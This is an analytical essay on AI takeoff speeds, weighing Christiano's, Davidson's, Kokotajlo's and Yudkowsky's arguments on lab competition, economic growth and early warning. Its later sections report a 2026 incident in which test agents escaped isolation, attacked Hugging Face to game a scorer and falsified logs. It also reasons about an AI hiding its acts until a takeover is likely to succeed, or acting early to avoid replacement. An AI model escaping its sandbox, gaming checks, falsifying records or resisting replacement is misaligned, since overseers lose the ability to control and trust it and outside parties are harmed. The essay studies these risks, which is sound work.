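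In *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, Davidson assumes that AI improves continuously as developers use more computing power for training and find better algorithms. Epoch AI's *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds* put his model online so that anyone could enter their own assumptions. Davidson estimates that takeoff would last about three years, from when AI could take over a fifth of people's cognitive work, weighted by economic value, to when it could take over all of it. He counts only tasks that organizations could profitably hand to AI within a year if they made it a priority. *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds* reports that he expected significantly superhuman AI less than a year after the end of takeoff.

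Davidson also generalized Christiano's test of output doublings by dividing each doubling time by the next. If output takes 24 years to double, then 8, then 2, then 1, the ratios are 3, 4 and 2. Davidson called takeoff fast if any ratio was 4 or more and slow if all of them were 2 or less. Christiano's best guess in 2017 had been ratios of about 2. Davidson expected a couple of ratios of 3 or 4, with later ones settling slightly below 2. He thought a ratio above 8 was more than 20% likely, but also found it plausible that no ratio would reach 2.

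These forecasts were bold by historical standards. No ratio exceeds 2.7 in the estimates of past output that Davidson used, which begin in 5000 BC. A ratio above 8 would mean, for example, that output doubles in sixteen years and then again in less than two. Someone who thinks AI will improve smoothly can therefore still expect the economy to look fairly normal until very late, which leaves rivals little time to react. Davidson made these forecasts in early 2023, and they are best read as a record of what a careful gradualist believed then.

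His model also doesn't predict how many labs there will be. Its measures of ability cover all the world's AI systems together, so it gives the same result whether one company owns them all or twenty companies share them. Linking speed to the number of actors takes a separate argument, which is only as strong as its assumption that progress spreads when it has time to.

The number of labs also depends on when takeoff begins. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* (2023), by two people outside OpenAI who were trying to make the best case for its strategy, accepted that a slow, continuous takeoff probably means more actors than a sudden jump by one lab, but noted that only a handful of labs, all Western, were then at the frontier. A longer wait might bring more, because commercial incentives could grow, entry could get cheaper, other labs could catch up, and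 staff could leave to start their own. On this account, a smooth takeoff that began early might have fewer competitors than a sudden one that began twenty years later.

### The gaps since 2024

Evidence on real labs has improved since then. Epoch AI found that the lead changed 17 times between February 2024 and June 2026, and the median time in the lead was about seven weeks. This would be very unlikely if one lab had been far ahead throughout.

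The seven weeks don't measure how far ahead the leader was. If two equal labs each released a model every fourteen weeks, staggered by seven weeks, the lead would change every seven weeks even though neither lab's research was ahead. If one lab were four months ahead, its latest release would always beat anything its rival could release, and the lead would never change. Frequent changes therefore suggest that the leader's real advantage was usually shorter than the time between its own releases. This holds only if labs release their best systems reasonably soon, and counting lead changes would miss a lab that keeps its best models for its own use.

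In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that open models, which anyone with enough hardware can download and run, were about four months behind the best closed ones. If ability doubles every four months, the best closed models were about twice as capable. The estimate is good evidence for the many-actors claim as it applied in mid-2026, because with open models only about four months behind, the group near the frontier extends well beyond the companies that take turns having the best model. By then, AI companies were investing on roughly the scale that Christiano had thought would make it hard for any one of them to pull ahead.

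But how much a four-month lag matters depends on the pace of progress. If ability doubled every month, a four-month lag would mean a 16-fold difference in ability, and developers of open models would have to get within a month of the leaders to stay within a factor of two. Kokotajlo's correction gives some reason to expect the lag to shrink, as long as these developers can use the same discoveries as the leaders. If they mainly repeat what the leaders did four months earlier, the lag stays the same and the gap in ability grows as progress speeds up, like the distance to the second car on the highway.

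### Computing power and automated research

A company that steals a rival's model or copies its ideas still needs enough chips to run as many AIs as the rival. Davidson's report treats the number of AIs that the world can run as a separate quantity from how good they are. He took a common estimate that the human brain performs about 10^15 operations per second, and noted that in 2023 a chip capable of about 10^14 cost a dollar an hour to rent. Running the equivalent of a brain would then take ten chips. A company with a million of them could run 100,000 such AIs, and a company with 100,000 chips could run 10,000. If the smaller company stole the larger one's model on the day it was finished, the two would have equally good AIs, but the larger company could still run ten times as many.

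Few companies can afford the largest clusters of chips, which limits the number of competitors more than any secret does. But three companies with similar amounts of hardware can stay level as long as none buys out the others or finds a much better use for its hardware. Concentrated computing power is therefore strong evidence against dozens of leading labs, but much weaker evidence against three or four.

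Automated research threatens the close race more directly. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that its Claude models led 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. Humans still supervised this work. Anthropic used its own models to rate it, so the figures need independent checking. They also cover only one company's work, so they aren't comparable to Kokotajlo's 30%, which is a share of the whole world's important research.

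A rough calculation shows how such a figure could affect a lead. If the 26% takes no time and people do the remaining 74% at their old speed, the lab works 1/0.74, or 1.35, times as fast. In a year it makes about sixteen months of progress and gains four months on a rival without such help, as long as the whole gap Epoch AI estimated for open models. If the share were 80%, the lab would work five times as fast and gain four years in the same year. These assumptions are generous because much research has to wait for experiments to run on a limited supply of chips.

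A rival would probably have some such help too, however. If it automates its research four months after the leader does, it follows the same path and stays four months behind. But if ability used to double every four months and research now goes five times as fast, those four months contain five doublings instead of one. The leader's advantage grows from a factor of 2 to a factor of 32, even though there was no jump and the rival is still four months behind.

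## Whether weaker AI is in wide use first

A lab far ahead of its rivals can still sell its older systems to anyone who will pay, so the number of labs near the frontier doesn't determine how widely people use AI. Christiano expected weaker AI to spread so far that world output would double over four years before the most powerful systems arrived. For that to happen, what AI can do, how much people use it, and how much of its benefit economists can measure would have to rise roughly together.

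Suppose AI could raise world output by 30% if everyone used it wherever it helped. If people use it for only a fifth of that work, output rises by 6%. If half of that gain comes in forms that economists don't count, such as free answers to questions people would never have paid for, measured output rises by 3%. Spread over three years, that adds about one percentage point a year to growth. Output would have to grow 19% a year to double in four years.

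Davidson's *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds* distinguished "capabilities takeoff", the speed at which AI's abilities improve, from "impact takeoff", the speed at which its effect on some part of the world grows. Decisions about deployment affect impact much more than ability, and there may not be much time to make them. Davidson's main estimate assumed that training AGI with the algorithms of 2020 would take about 10³⁶ calculations. If it took about 10³¹ instead, he would have given a 40% chance to a capabilities takeoff of less than a year and a 70% chance to one of less than three. A hospital that needs two years to approve new software would be without the new AI for most of such a takeoff.

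### Kokotajlo's case against output as a measure

In a 2020 essay, Daniel Kokotajlo argued against using economic output to forecast AI or measure takeoff. He thought people should care about the "point of no return", when humanity loses most of its ability to reduce the risk from AI. This could come years before any catastrophe, for instance if people deploy a flawed system so widely that they can no longer withdraw it.

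Growth speeds up after AI gains certain abilities and people put them to use. The point of no return also follows from certain abilities after some delay, but the abilities may be different and the delay may be shorter. Kokotajlo put the burden of proof on anyone who expects the two events to come together, who would have to argue that both the abilities and the delays are similar. He gave several ways in which the point of no return could come first:

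- **Different skills.** Winning at politics or war may turn out to be easier for AI than doing most jobs.
- **Cost.** An AI that costs a million dollars a day to run can't replace an office worker, but one copy might be enough to run a political faction from behind the scenes.
- **Time.** Speeding up the whole economy means designing products, testing them and building factories. Hernán Cortés needed about two years to conquer Mexico.
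- **Hoarding.** In a cold war between superpowers, most of the best AI research might not be for sale.
- **Persuasion.** A misaligned AI might only have to convince officials that the researchers who distrust it are paranoid. Many respected people would probably be telling them so already.

Kokotajlo's historical example was European conquest. By 1700, European powers ruled most of the Americas, the Philippines and the East Indies, and dominated the world's oceans, but world economic growth did not pick up much until around 1850. Christiano had compared a slow takeoff to an Industrial Revolution that runs 10 to 100 times faster, and Kokotajlo concluded that conquest might come before the growth in a slow takeoff too.

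Christiano replied that growth in Europe was already unusual by 1700. Britain's population, a rough guide to its output, grew by 0.14% a year from 1000 to 1500, 0.39% from 1500 to 1700, and 0.76% from 1700 to 1820. Kokotajlo accepted that his example was weaker than he had thought, and agreed that the output of the leading countries was a better guide than world output.

This answer helps Christiano less than it seems to, because his criterion is based on world output. Britain had 8.6 million people in 1700, about 1.4% of the world's population, so even a large change there barely affected world output. If AI first transforms one country or a few companies, world output may stay close to its trend while the balance of power shifts.

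Kokotajlo also described two cases in which he thought Christiano's output test gave the wrong answer. In one, firms take years to adopt each new technology. Robots and self-driving cars exist but are rare, many labs compete, AI has failed in visible ways and the public is alarmed. A misaligned system then takes over faster than the robots can spread, and growth goes from 3% a year to 300% without stopping at 30%. By the test, this takeoff is fast. In the other, a government and a technology company pool their computers and build a human-level AI that costs $10,000 per hour of thinking. It quickly neutralizes everyone who might stop it, but it is too expensive to change the economy soon. Output doubles over four years before it doubles in one, so by the same test this takeoff is slow.

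Kokotajlo proposed calling a takeoff slow to the extent that five things happen before the point of no return: small failures give people a chance to learn, many kinds of AI are in use, people are worried about AI, many projects share in the progress, and the world has already become strange. This list is closer to what people want to know, but it makes many actors and early warning part of what "slow" means, so people who adopt it can't offer slowness as a reason to expect them. He thought the five conditions probably went together with a four-year doubling, though not very closely.

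According to Kokotajlo, Christiano still expected growth to speed up before the point of no return, partly because AI products would take much less time to develop than past products. Firms could then put a system to work in the months or years before anyone had a substantially better one. The two therefore disagreed mainly about how long adoption takes.

### When half of the basket gets cheap

Economists use prices to add up cars, haircuts and legal advice, which causes problems when AI makes some things much cheaper and not others. Suppose a household spends $100 a year, half on things AI can produce, such as software and legal advice, and half on things it can't, such as land and haircuts. One way to measure the household's gain is to calculate how many times over it could now buy its old basket of goods with the same $100.

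| Price of the half AI can produce | Cost of the old basket | Baskets that $100 buys |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | $100 | 1.00 |
| Halved | $75 | 1.33 |
| Cut to a tenth | $55 | 1.82 |
| Cut to a ten-thousandth | About $50 | 2.00 |

Halving the price of half the goods raises output by a third. If that takes four years, growth is about 7.5% a year, well short of a four-year doubling. One of Christiano's readers pointed out that a tenfold price cut and a ten-thousandfold price cut give nearly the same output, although they would lead to very different worlds. Christiano had offered his criterion as a sign that "crazy stuff" would already be happening, and the reader thought a fixed basket of goods could miss most of it.

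The objection is weaker if economists keep updating the basket, as statistical offices generally do. If the household keeps spending half its money on the cheap goods, it buys ten times as many of them after a tenfold price cut, and an updated measure shows output rising about 3.2-fold. But most people want only so much legal advice. As it gets cheaper, they will probably spend a smaller share of their income on it and a larger share on things like land and haircuts. Output growth then depends mainly on growth in the things AI can't yet produce.

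Christiano has come to accept part of this. In a comment on *A slow takeoff might still look fast*, he thought it fairly likely that takeoff would be fast by some measures of output and slow by others, depending mostly on how much people value AI research compared with other mental work. A lab sells nothing when it uses its own AI to design the next one, so the statistics may include little more than the cost of the chips and electricity, however important the research is.

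### Permission and habit

When Yudkowsky and Christiano argued about the essay in 2021, Yudkowsky expected institutions to keep most of AI's benefits out of the economy until after somebody had built the dangerous system. He said governments could already raise output enormously by opening their borders and letting people build more houses, but had made both illegal. He saw no reason they would let AIs build the houses. Flawless machine translation might arrive years before AGI, but many barriers to trade and hiring abroad have nothing to do with language.

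He thought that rules in rich economies block small improvements, and that only improvements big enough to get around the rules succeed. An electronic currency 10% better than its predecessors fails because regulators have already shut the predecessors down, while Bitcoin grew to a trillion dollars because they could not easily stop it. By this reasoning, AI would have little effect on the economy until it was powerful enough to overrule governments, and by then people would have more serious concerns than economic growth.

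Christiano answered by listing things AI could improve without much interference: factories, solar panels, robots, semiconductors, mining equipment, power lines and the many components of data centers. He expected some governments to forbid this, but thought it unlikely that all would. He also didn't think the change had to involve many people at first. Google was already about 1% of the American economy, and in his scenario Google and its peers would make up 10–20%. A participant in a later discussion added that countries would follow one another once they saw they were falling behind. The participant argued that governments tolerate rules that slow growth a little when growth is 2% or 3% a year, but would be unlikely to if a neighbor were growing by 20% or 30%.

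Pressure from faster-growing neighbors is a good reason to doubt that regulation could hold back a transformed economy for decades. It is a weaker reason to doubt a delay of four years, because a government has to see the neighbor's growth, believe that AI caused it, and change its laws before it can catch up. Firms' need to reorganize around AI could also cause delay. The economists Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt have summarized research on general-purpose technologies such as the steam engine, the electric dynamo and the computer. These raise output in the long run, but the cost of reorganizing around them can lower output and productivity for a while. If AI follows that pattern, measured output and productivity could be lower in its early years than they would have been without it.

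Christiano conceded during the chat that a hard takeoff, which he was arguing against, was "very likely" if people refused to use AI to speed up AI research, or were unable to for reasons unrelated to its abilities, and then one day became willing. Another reader argued that the slow adoption in Yudkowsky's examples gives no reason to expect a jump in the technology itself, only to expect that gradual progress will have few economic consequences. Both points can be true, because abilities can rise smoothly behind a barrier and then affect the economy all at once if the barrier falls.

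### How much revenue would settle the question

World output is a late indicator of takeoff, so Christiano later proposed watching the revenue of general AI systems, which he guessed would be about $1 billion in 2023. In a slow takeoff, he expected this revenue to reach tens of trillions of dollars a year before growth became explosive, so automating the rest of the economy would continue the earlier trend. In a fast takeoff, revenue would stay below that level until explosive growth began. He imagined that people who expected a fast takeoff might put the maximum revenue before then anywhere from $10 million, roughly what a team of ten might earn, to $10 trillion.

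That range covers six factors of ten. If people who expect a fast takeoff spread their probability evenly across the six, revenue of $1 billion rules out a third of that probability because it has passed two of them, and revenue of $100 billion rules out two-thirds because it has passed four. Someone who began with even odds between slow and fast should then favor slow by three to one.

One critic rejected the whole procedure. The critic expected AGI to work differently from language models, and so had no particular forecast for language model revenue. The critic compared this to the law of conservation of energy, which isn't discredited by its failure to predict the half-life of tritium. The critic also argued that the translation industry alone was worth about $60 billion a year, so nobody should have been surprised that AI could earn $1 billion. Christiano replied that anybody who expects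 a fast takeoff is also predicting that ordinary AI won't transform the world first, so some amount of revenue must count against the prediction, even if nobody can agree on the figure.

Christiano and the critic were each partly right. The internet earned a great deal of money without changing the outlook for AGI, so the first $100 billion of AI revenue is weaker evidence than Christiano's even spread suggests. But the critic could not make the same argument about $10 trillion. Most of the evidence will come if revenue passes the low trillions, because few people who expect a fast takeoff would have put the limit on revenue before takeoff any higher.

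Over the same period, Christiano became less confident that takeoff would be slow. In a comment on *A slow takeoff might still look fast*, he raised his probability of a fast takeoff from about 30% to 40–50%, though nearly all of it was now on scenarios close to his dividing line between slow and fast. He put less than 10% on more extreme scenarios in which overwhelming AI appears almost out of nowhere. He thought the biggest question was probably how large AI revenue would be before transformative AI. Takeoff would very likely be slow if revenue reached tens of trillions of dollars, but at tens or hundreds of billions, the answer would depend heavily on how much value people placed on speculative investments in AI.

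Christiano also thought that people and AI would produce more together than the sum of what each could produce alone, which would slow takeoff by spreading the gains over more years. An AI that can handle an hour's work but not a month's project is still very useful to somebody who can plan the project. He saw perhaps a 30% chance that this effect alone would make takeoff clearly slow. A reader answered that the remaining human work would limit the speed of the whole project. If AI does 90% of a project instantly and people do the last 10% at their old speed, the project goes ten times as fast. It can go faster only if AI takes over part of the last 10%, so the biggest gains would come at the end.

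### Use, revenue and growth in 2026

By September 2026 OpenAI had 1.2 billion weekly users, about one person in seven. Systems much weaker than AGI are therefore already in wide use, in the ordinary sense of the phrase.

Use by businesses is less widespread. According to the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, the share of American firms that said they used AI, in answer to the same US Census survey question, rose from about 18% to about 22% in eight months. If AI's ability doubles every four months, it quadrupled in that time, while the share of firms grew by about a fifth. The survey doesn't measure how much each firm uses AI, so a firm that drafts a few emails with it counts the same as one that has rebuilt its work around it. Revenue from AI reflects that difference better, and it has grown much faster than the share of firms.

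Axios reported in late September, from unnamed sources, that OpenAI's annual recurring revenue was near $70 billion. A month earlier, Reuters had reported from a single source that Anthropic's annualized revenue had passed $65 billion by the end of July. Such figures are usually a recent month's revenue multiplied by twelve, and no audit of either has been published. Together they come to about $135 billion, past the $100 billion mark on Christiano's scale and about 0.1% of world output. If the total tripled every year, it would reach $10 trillion in about four years. His forecast of tens of trillions before explosive growth therefore requires both very fast revenue growth and enough time for it.

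World economic growth has hardly changed. The International Monetary Fund (IMF) puts it at 3.5% in 2025 and forecasts 3.1% for 2026 and 3.4% for 2027, according to The Straits Times' *IMF says AI investment propping up global growth* (2026).

| | Latest figure | What a four-year doubling takes |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in a year | 3.5% (2025) | 19% |
| Growth over four years at that rate | 15% | 100% |
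| Time for output to double at that rate | 20 years | 4 years |

War in the Middle East and high oil prices were holding growth down in 2026, so a normal total could hide a large contribution from AI. The IMF credits AI with offsetting part of the damage, but mainly because companies are spending so much on building it. According to Mint's *IMF raises India's growth forecast for FY27 and FY28* (2026), heavy investment is going into chips, data centers and power generation before any widespread improvement in productivity has appeared. Taiwan's economy should grow by 10.7% in 2026 because it supplies much of the hardware to buyers who hope AI will become widely useful. That is above the 10% that Yudkowsky had accepted as a sign of a slow takeoff, but he meant growth of the whole world economy, with AI clearly in wide enough use to cause it.

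Christiano's criterion doesn't distinguish money spent on building AI from money earned by using it. He expected both, and predicted "massive scaleups in semiconductor manufacturing" and enormous speculative investment shortly before takeoff. The spending of 2026 therefore fits what he expected to see before takeoff. But a construction boom can end without changing how people work. In one of the IMF's scenarios, AI disappoints investors, American shares fall by 20%, and global growth is 1.1% lower than in the main forecast by 2028.

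The IMF's optimistic scenario, in which companies build more AI than expected and productivity rises further and sooner, is also modest. It puts world output in 2029 at 0.6% above the main forecast, according to 央广网's *IMF小幅上调全球增长预期 AI投资支撑经济韧性* (2026), a report on the website of China's national radio network. That adds roughly 0.2 percentage points a year to growth, whereas doubling output in four years would require adding about 16. Economists base such forecasts on past relationships between investment and growth, so they would probably miss the start of something like a takeoff. According to the same report, studies find large gains from AI in particular tasks but much smaller effects in economy-wide data.

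### What the labs have and the public doesn't

The public can use only what the labs release, even if it adopts every product at once. In two cases from the autumn of 2026, labs held something back in different ways.

OpenAI classed its flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, as its first to reach "Critical" cyber capability, the highest level in its safety framework. It then began selling a version that refuses advanced cyber requests, and said it would limit the full cyber functions to a small group of testers. This partly matches both Yudkowsky's expectation that developers would hold back an AGI that was too dangerous to use and Christiano's that competition and profit would bring useful systems to market early.

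In October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematics papers by a model it had not released. Many include proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step, and OpenAI warned that the results without such proofs could contain errors. Mathematicians can build on the papers, but the public could not use the model, so a company could not buy it to work on its own engineering problems.

Neither case proves a long delay. OpenAI had made its first claim based on the mathematics model only the month before, so outsiders learned of the model soon after it produced important results. A gap of a few months is also short compared with the years many firms take to adopt new software. The same gap would matter much more if progress sped up, just as a fixed lead over a rival would.

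The cyber restriction bears more directly on the wide-use claim. A developer may have more reason to withhold an ability that helps people attack computer networks than to sell it. If labs release ordinary abilities quickly and hold back dangerous ones, the public will be less familiar with the abilities that most affect its safety. This policy is sensible for a lab, but it makes wide use a poorer guide to what the strongest systems can do.

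### "Fast" by Christiano's own test

More recently, people have argued that if powerful AI is only a few years away, the takeoff now under way is fast in Christiano's sense. One participant in such a discussion wrote that AI's abilities had turned out more uneven than people had expected before language models. Existing systems are not AGI, but they are better than most people in some areas and are speeding up work in programming and mathematics. The participant concluded that takeoff had begun, under conditions quite different from those people used to model.

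Another participant answered that the conditions were not so different, because Christiano's argument had largely been about society. Christiano had expected weaker AI to transform the world before transformative AI arrived, which the participant thought had clearly not happened yet. On this view, anyone who believed that takeoff had begun, or who expected powerful AI within a few years, was describing a fast takeoff. The participant believed neither claim.

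AI is also changing work outside programming and mathematics, according to the IMF's managing director, Kristalina Georgieva. She called the change a "slow moving tsunami", estimating that it will eventually improve, downgrade or eliminate about 40% of jobs worldwide, and said some of the effect is already visible (The Korea Times, *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year*, 2026).

Such changes don't make the forecast about output correct, because jobs can change a great deal without the economy growing by 19% a year. Suppose the first one-year doubling of world output begins in January 2029. Takeoff would then be slow only if output had doubled over an earlier four-year period, the latest possible being 2025 to 2028. With the IMF's figures of 3.5% growth in 2025 and 3.1% in 2026, output would have to grow by another 87% over the following two years, or about 37% a year. If it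 grew by the forecast 3.4% in 2027, it would have to grow by 81% in 2028.

Somebody who expects explosive growth that soon should therefore expect a fast takeoff by Christiano's test, even if the systems themselves improve smoothly. But a person who expects it in the late 2030s can still hold Christiano's original view, because AI revenue would have at least a decade to grow from hundreds of billions of dollars to tens of trillions. Christiano has said he thinks the 2030s are the most likely decade for transformative AI.

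## Whether failures show in time to act

A lab can notice that a system misbehaves even if nobody outside the lab uses it, so early warning doesn't require AI to spread through the economy first. But it takes more than weaker systems arriving before stronger ones. Four things have to happen:

1. Weaker systems misbehave in ways that resemble what stronger ones might do.
2. Somebody sees the misbehavior.
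3. People understand it as a sign of worse to come.
4. They respond effectively before stronger systems arrive.

If each of the four steps had an 80% chance of happening once the earlier ones had, the chance of all four happening would be 0.8⁴, or about 41%. Gradual progress may offer several tries, and three independent tries would raise the chance of at least one success to about 79%. But the tries aren't independent, because the same people with the same habits respond each time.

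### What gradual progress contributes

Larsen complains in *Thomas Larsen's Shortform* that people easily smuggle other ideas into "slow takeoff", such as the idea that everyone will have woken up to the danger. Gradual progress gives the most support to the first step in the argument, that faults will appear in weaker systems first. If a fault comes from the way developers train AI, a slightly weaker system trained the same way will probably share some of it. But some faults need an ability that weaker systems lack. An AI can't mislead its operators until it has some idea of what they believe, so smooth progress implies only that the first attempts will be clumsy.

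Gradual progress is no reason to expect that anyone will see those attempts. As AI systems become more capable, they also get better at hiding them, and people have more systems to watch.

Whether people understand what they see depends on whether lessons from weaker systems carry over to stronger ones. *Continuity Assumptions*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, contrasts systems that may be misaligned but are bad at deceiving people with systems that model their overseers too well for the overseers to notice. If there is a sharp break between the two, methods that work on the first kind may fail on the second, and there will be no "fire alarms". Someone could consistently expect both a continuous takeoff and this break. According to the post, people who assume continuity in one respect tend to assume it in others. This pattern in their intuitions is not evidence that the different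 kinds of continuity occur together.

The time available for a response depends on the calendar. One writer on takeoff separated sudden jumps from fast progress and from a short wait in calendar time, and asked of each whether people would see AGI coming and whether one actor could win:

| Course of progress | Would people see AGI coming? | Could one actor get beyond everyone else's control? |
|---|---|---|
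| Sudden jump to AGI | The jump would raise the alarm, perhaps too late | Presumably |
| Smooth but short | The upheaval might raise the alarm, with little time left | Maybe, since a lab can keep a secret for a few months |
| Smooth and long | Perhaps not, because people get used to each change | Probably not, because others have AI nearly as powerful |

Smooth progress may therefore give the weakest warning, even though it best protects against a single winner. But it could also give people AIs almost as capable as AGI, which could help them do a lot of safety research quickly, provided that people can trust the help.

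A jump in AI capabilities makes it harder to respond to failures. *takes on takeoff* lists two possible consequences, "less/negative time between a warning shot and the End" and a false sense of security if safety methods stop working after the jump. Smooth progress removes the jump, but it doesn't add calendar time for a response.

### An AI with a reason to wait

Yudkowsky objected that an AI would keep quiet while it could hide only 95% of what it was doing, and act once it could hide everything. In his 2021 exchange with Christiano, he also thought an AI would behave differently if it were very certain of complete concealment than if it were only moderately sure.

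A steady improvement could have this effect. Suppose, for example, that seizing control takes 100 separate acts and the attempt fails if people notice any of them.

| Chance that one act goes unnoticed | Chance that all 100 do |
|---|---|
| 95% | 0.6% |
| 99% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 90% |

An AI that understands these odds waits through the stage in the first row and probably the one in the second. Its operators see nothing wrong, although it is getting better at hiding. Astral Codex Ten's example of an AI that spends a year pretending to be weaker than it is relies on the same incentive to wait.

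A gradualist can reply that some AIs will misjudge the odds. If developers run 1,000 systems at the level of the first row and one in a hundred overestimates itself, ten will try, and people will almost certainly catch all ten. An AI that judges the odds correctly may also try early if it expects its developers to replace it. Suppose it has a 20% chance of success now. If it could have a 90% chance next year, it should wait. But if its developers will probably retire it next month in favor of a successor with different aims, its chance later may be 5%, and it should act now. Labs replace their models every few months, so some systems may have reason to try while they are still likely to fail.

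This reply is a good answer to the claim that there will be no warning at all, but it is weaker if a lab treats each discovery as a fault to remove. People catch the systems that are worst at hiding, so a developer who trains away every lie it finds may be left with systems whose lies it can't find. An AI may also be willing to wait for a successor that shares its aims.

Yudkowsky had also expected operators to be pleased with the first signs of concealment, because an AI that hides bad behavior can look like one that avoids it. To tell the two apart, operators would have to watch the AI when it believed that nobody was watching. That is possible with a weak system but gets harder as systems become better at recognizing tests.

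### A small disaster before the large one

Christiano predicted widespread alarm, and Yudkowsky replied by pointing to the response to Covid. He said the comparison was not an argument about takeoff speed, so a weak response could follow a gradual takeoff as easily as a sudden one.

He also pointed to the attacks of 11 September 2001. Somebody can use four large planes to kill 3,000 people without anybody first flying a small plane into a building and killing 100. Even if a smaller attack does come first, the world's response to it will be less than a thirtieth as large as its response to the larger one, because below some level of harm most people pay attention for a day or two and do nothing.

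That may be true of governments and the public, but a few people inside a lab can act on much less, because they don't need a consensus to stop a training run. Whether they stop it depends on who hears about the problem, who has the authority to act, and what the lab would lose from a delay. Until 2026 this was mostly speculation.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents were working on ExploitGym, a test of how well AI can find and use security flaws. OpenAI had meant to isolate them from the internet and each other. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), an unreleased research model did most of the damage. Its agents got around the isolation, shared discoveries on an improvised message board, and entered outside systems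 to look for help with the test.

OpenAI let three outside investigators examine part of the incident, two from METR, which tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, and one from Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that roughly 1,200 agents had used the board to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them took part in the attack. The agents recognized that the attack was unethical and outside their task, but they thought it would help the group's research into cheating, and they were inclined to help their peers.

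Many of them already had a way to get the answers to their tasks. They wrongly believed that the automatic scorer would also check how they had found each answer, so they attacked Hugging Face, mainly to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check this, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

The incident is strong evidence that weaker systems misbehave visibly before AI can do all the cognitive work people can. It also had identifiable causes. No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the test, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on the board. OpenAI also found that the model had cheated in increasingly complex ways during training, and that training had reinforced the cheating.

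### Seven weeks of signs

OpenAI's account, together with Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), allows a fairly detailed reconstruction of who knew what:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | During training, an agent leaves a note for other agents |
| 26 May | An agent reaches the internet without permission |
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees agents using the message board and the internet |
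| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert, and on-call staff let the evaluation continue |
| 5 July | Security staff open an incident after an outage that the agents caused |
| 8 July | The tests resume, and agents rebuild the message board |
| 11 July | Agents gain control of Hugging Face servers |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the intrusion |
| 19–20 July | After another alert, OpenAI starts stopping the tests and links its agents to the intrusion |

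People saw the misbehavior more than six weeks before the break-in, and an alert reached the staff on duty two weeks before it, but they did not understand what they were seeing. The OpenAI leaders who handled the outage in July did not know about the message board or grasp how much it mattered. They treated the misbehavior as a server problem, so they removed exposed passwords, closed a security hole and restarted the tests. Yudkowsky had feared a different mistake, that operators would take concealment for good behavior.

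Willison (2026) points out in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that OpenAI learned it was responsible for the attack only when it asked Hugging Face, the victim, to cancel some stolen credentials and heard that Hugging Face had already done so.

OpenAI began stopping the tests 54 days after the first unauthorized use of the internet. In that time, the best systems become about 1.4 times as capable if ability doubles every four months, and 3.4 times as capable if it doubles every month. A 54-day response was late for Hugging Face in 2026, and the same delay would be much more dangerous during a faster takeoff, even a perfectly smooth one.

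OpenAI believes that better monitoring would have helped a great deal. It had software that read its models' chain of thought, the text in which a model reasons before it acts, but had not applied it to these tests. OpenAI says that the current version of that software would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That is plausible, but the estimate may be generous because OpenAI improved its monitoring with hindsight from this incident. In a later experiment, the instructions and software that OpenAI uses in its public products made the model more than 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure.

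### Signs of concealment

Wijk and colleagues found that at least 20% of the agents they studied showed clear interest in tampering with the records of their own actions. About 7% of the transcripts contained false entries, in which an agent appeared to run one command but ran another. All the falsifications they saw were small.

The agents tried to fool the automatic scorer even though anyone who read their reasoning could see their plans. This counts against the strongest version of the concealment objection, in which every AI behaves well until it can hide everything. It doesn't show what an AI would do if it were trying to fool its developers, because these agents mostly weren't.

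The warning also depends on people being able to read a model's reasoning. Wijk and colleagues report that the agents showed no sign of trying to falsify their chain of thought, although a scorer with the full transcript could have read it. If a future model reasons in a form that people can't follow, or learns to keep its plans out of the text, the same behavior will be much harder to catch. OpenAI reported in September 2026 that its model's reasoning had become harder to monitor, so the company's most relied-on way of seeing misbehavior was getting worse as its models improved.

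### Three ways to read the same incident

OpenAI called the break-in a "warning shot" for itself and for the world. Ajeya Cotra, one of the three investigators, wrote in a personal post, *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026), that she had expected a few agents that had separately escaped and wanted to steal answers. She was wrong about how many agents took part, how much they communicated, their motive, their willingness to make sacrifices for the group, and their effort to alter records.

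She felt that the incident was more than halfway from the known cases of cheating six months earlier to a full AI takeover, starting with the AI company itself. She thought that within six months, agents would probably be able to keep a hidden copy of themselves running inside a lab. They could then recruit newer models and weaken the systems meant to detect them. Because later groups of agents could hide better, she doubted people would get another warning as clear.

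Her "more than halfway" is a feeling about severity, since nobody has a scale for measuring it. But her underlying argument is an important qualification to the case for early warning. The most informative failures may come during a limited period, when systems are capable enough to do something alarming but not yet good at hiding it. Gradual progress makes such a period likely but doesn't determine how long it lasts.

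Others read the incident more mildly. Fortune (2026) quoted a Hugging Face employee who had helped write the company's account and who thought the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and had behaved somewhat cautiously. One reader of Cotra's post suggested that the system was just trying very hard to finish its task, and that communicating and hiding information had become useful for doing so. Another asked why OpenAI had not run the tests on computers without internet access.

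The mild reading explains much of what happened and suggests practical remedies, such as rewarding a model for admitting that a task is impossible. But it fits some of the evidence poorly. Several agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others, which a system pursuing only its own score would not do. And even if a model hides things only because it helps with a task, it is still hiding them. If the first sign of danger looks like ordinary overeagerness, reasonable people will disagree about whether it is a sign of danger.

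### Failures that nobody has found

We can learn little from visible failures about how many others there are. The three investigators spent a total of six days at OpenAI and mostly studied 7–13 July. Their remit excluded the earlier problems in training and the later break-in to OpenAI's own systems. They saw no agent succeed in rewriting a record after the fact, but Cotra couldn't rule out that some did after 13 July, or that the false entries were more extensive than the team had found.

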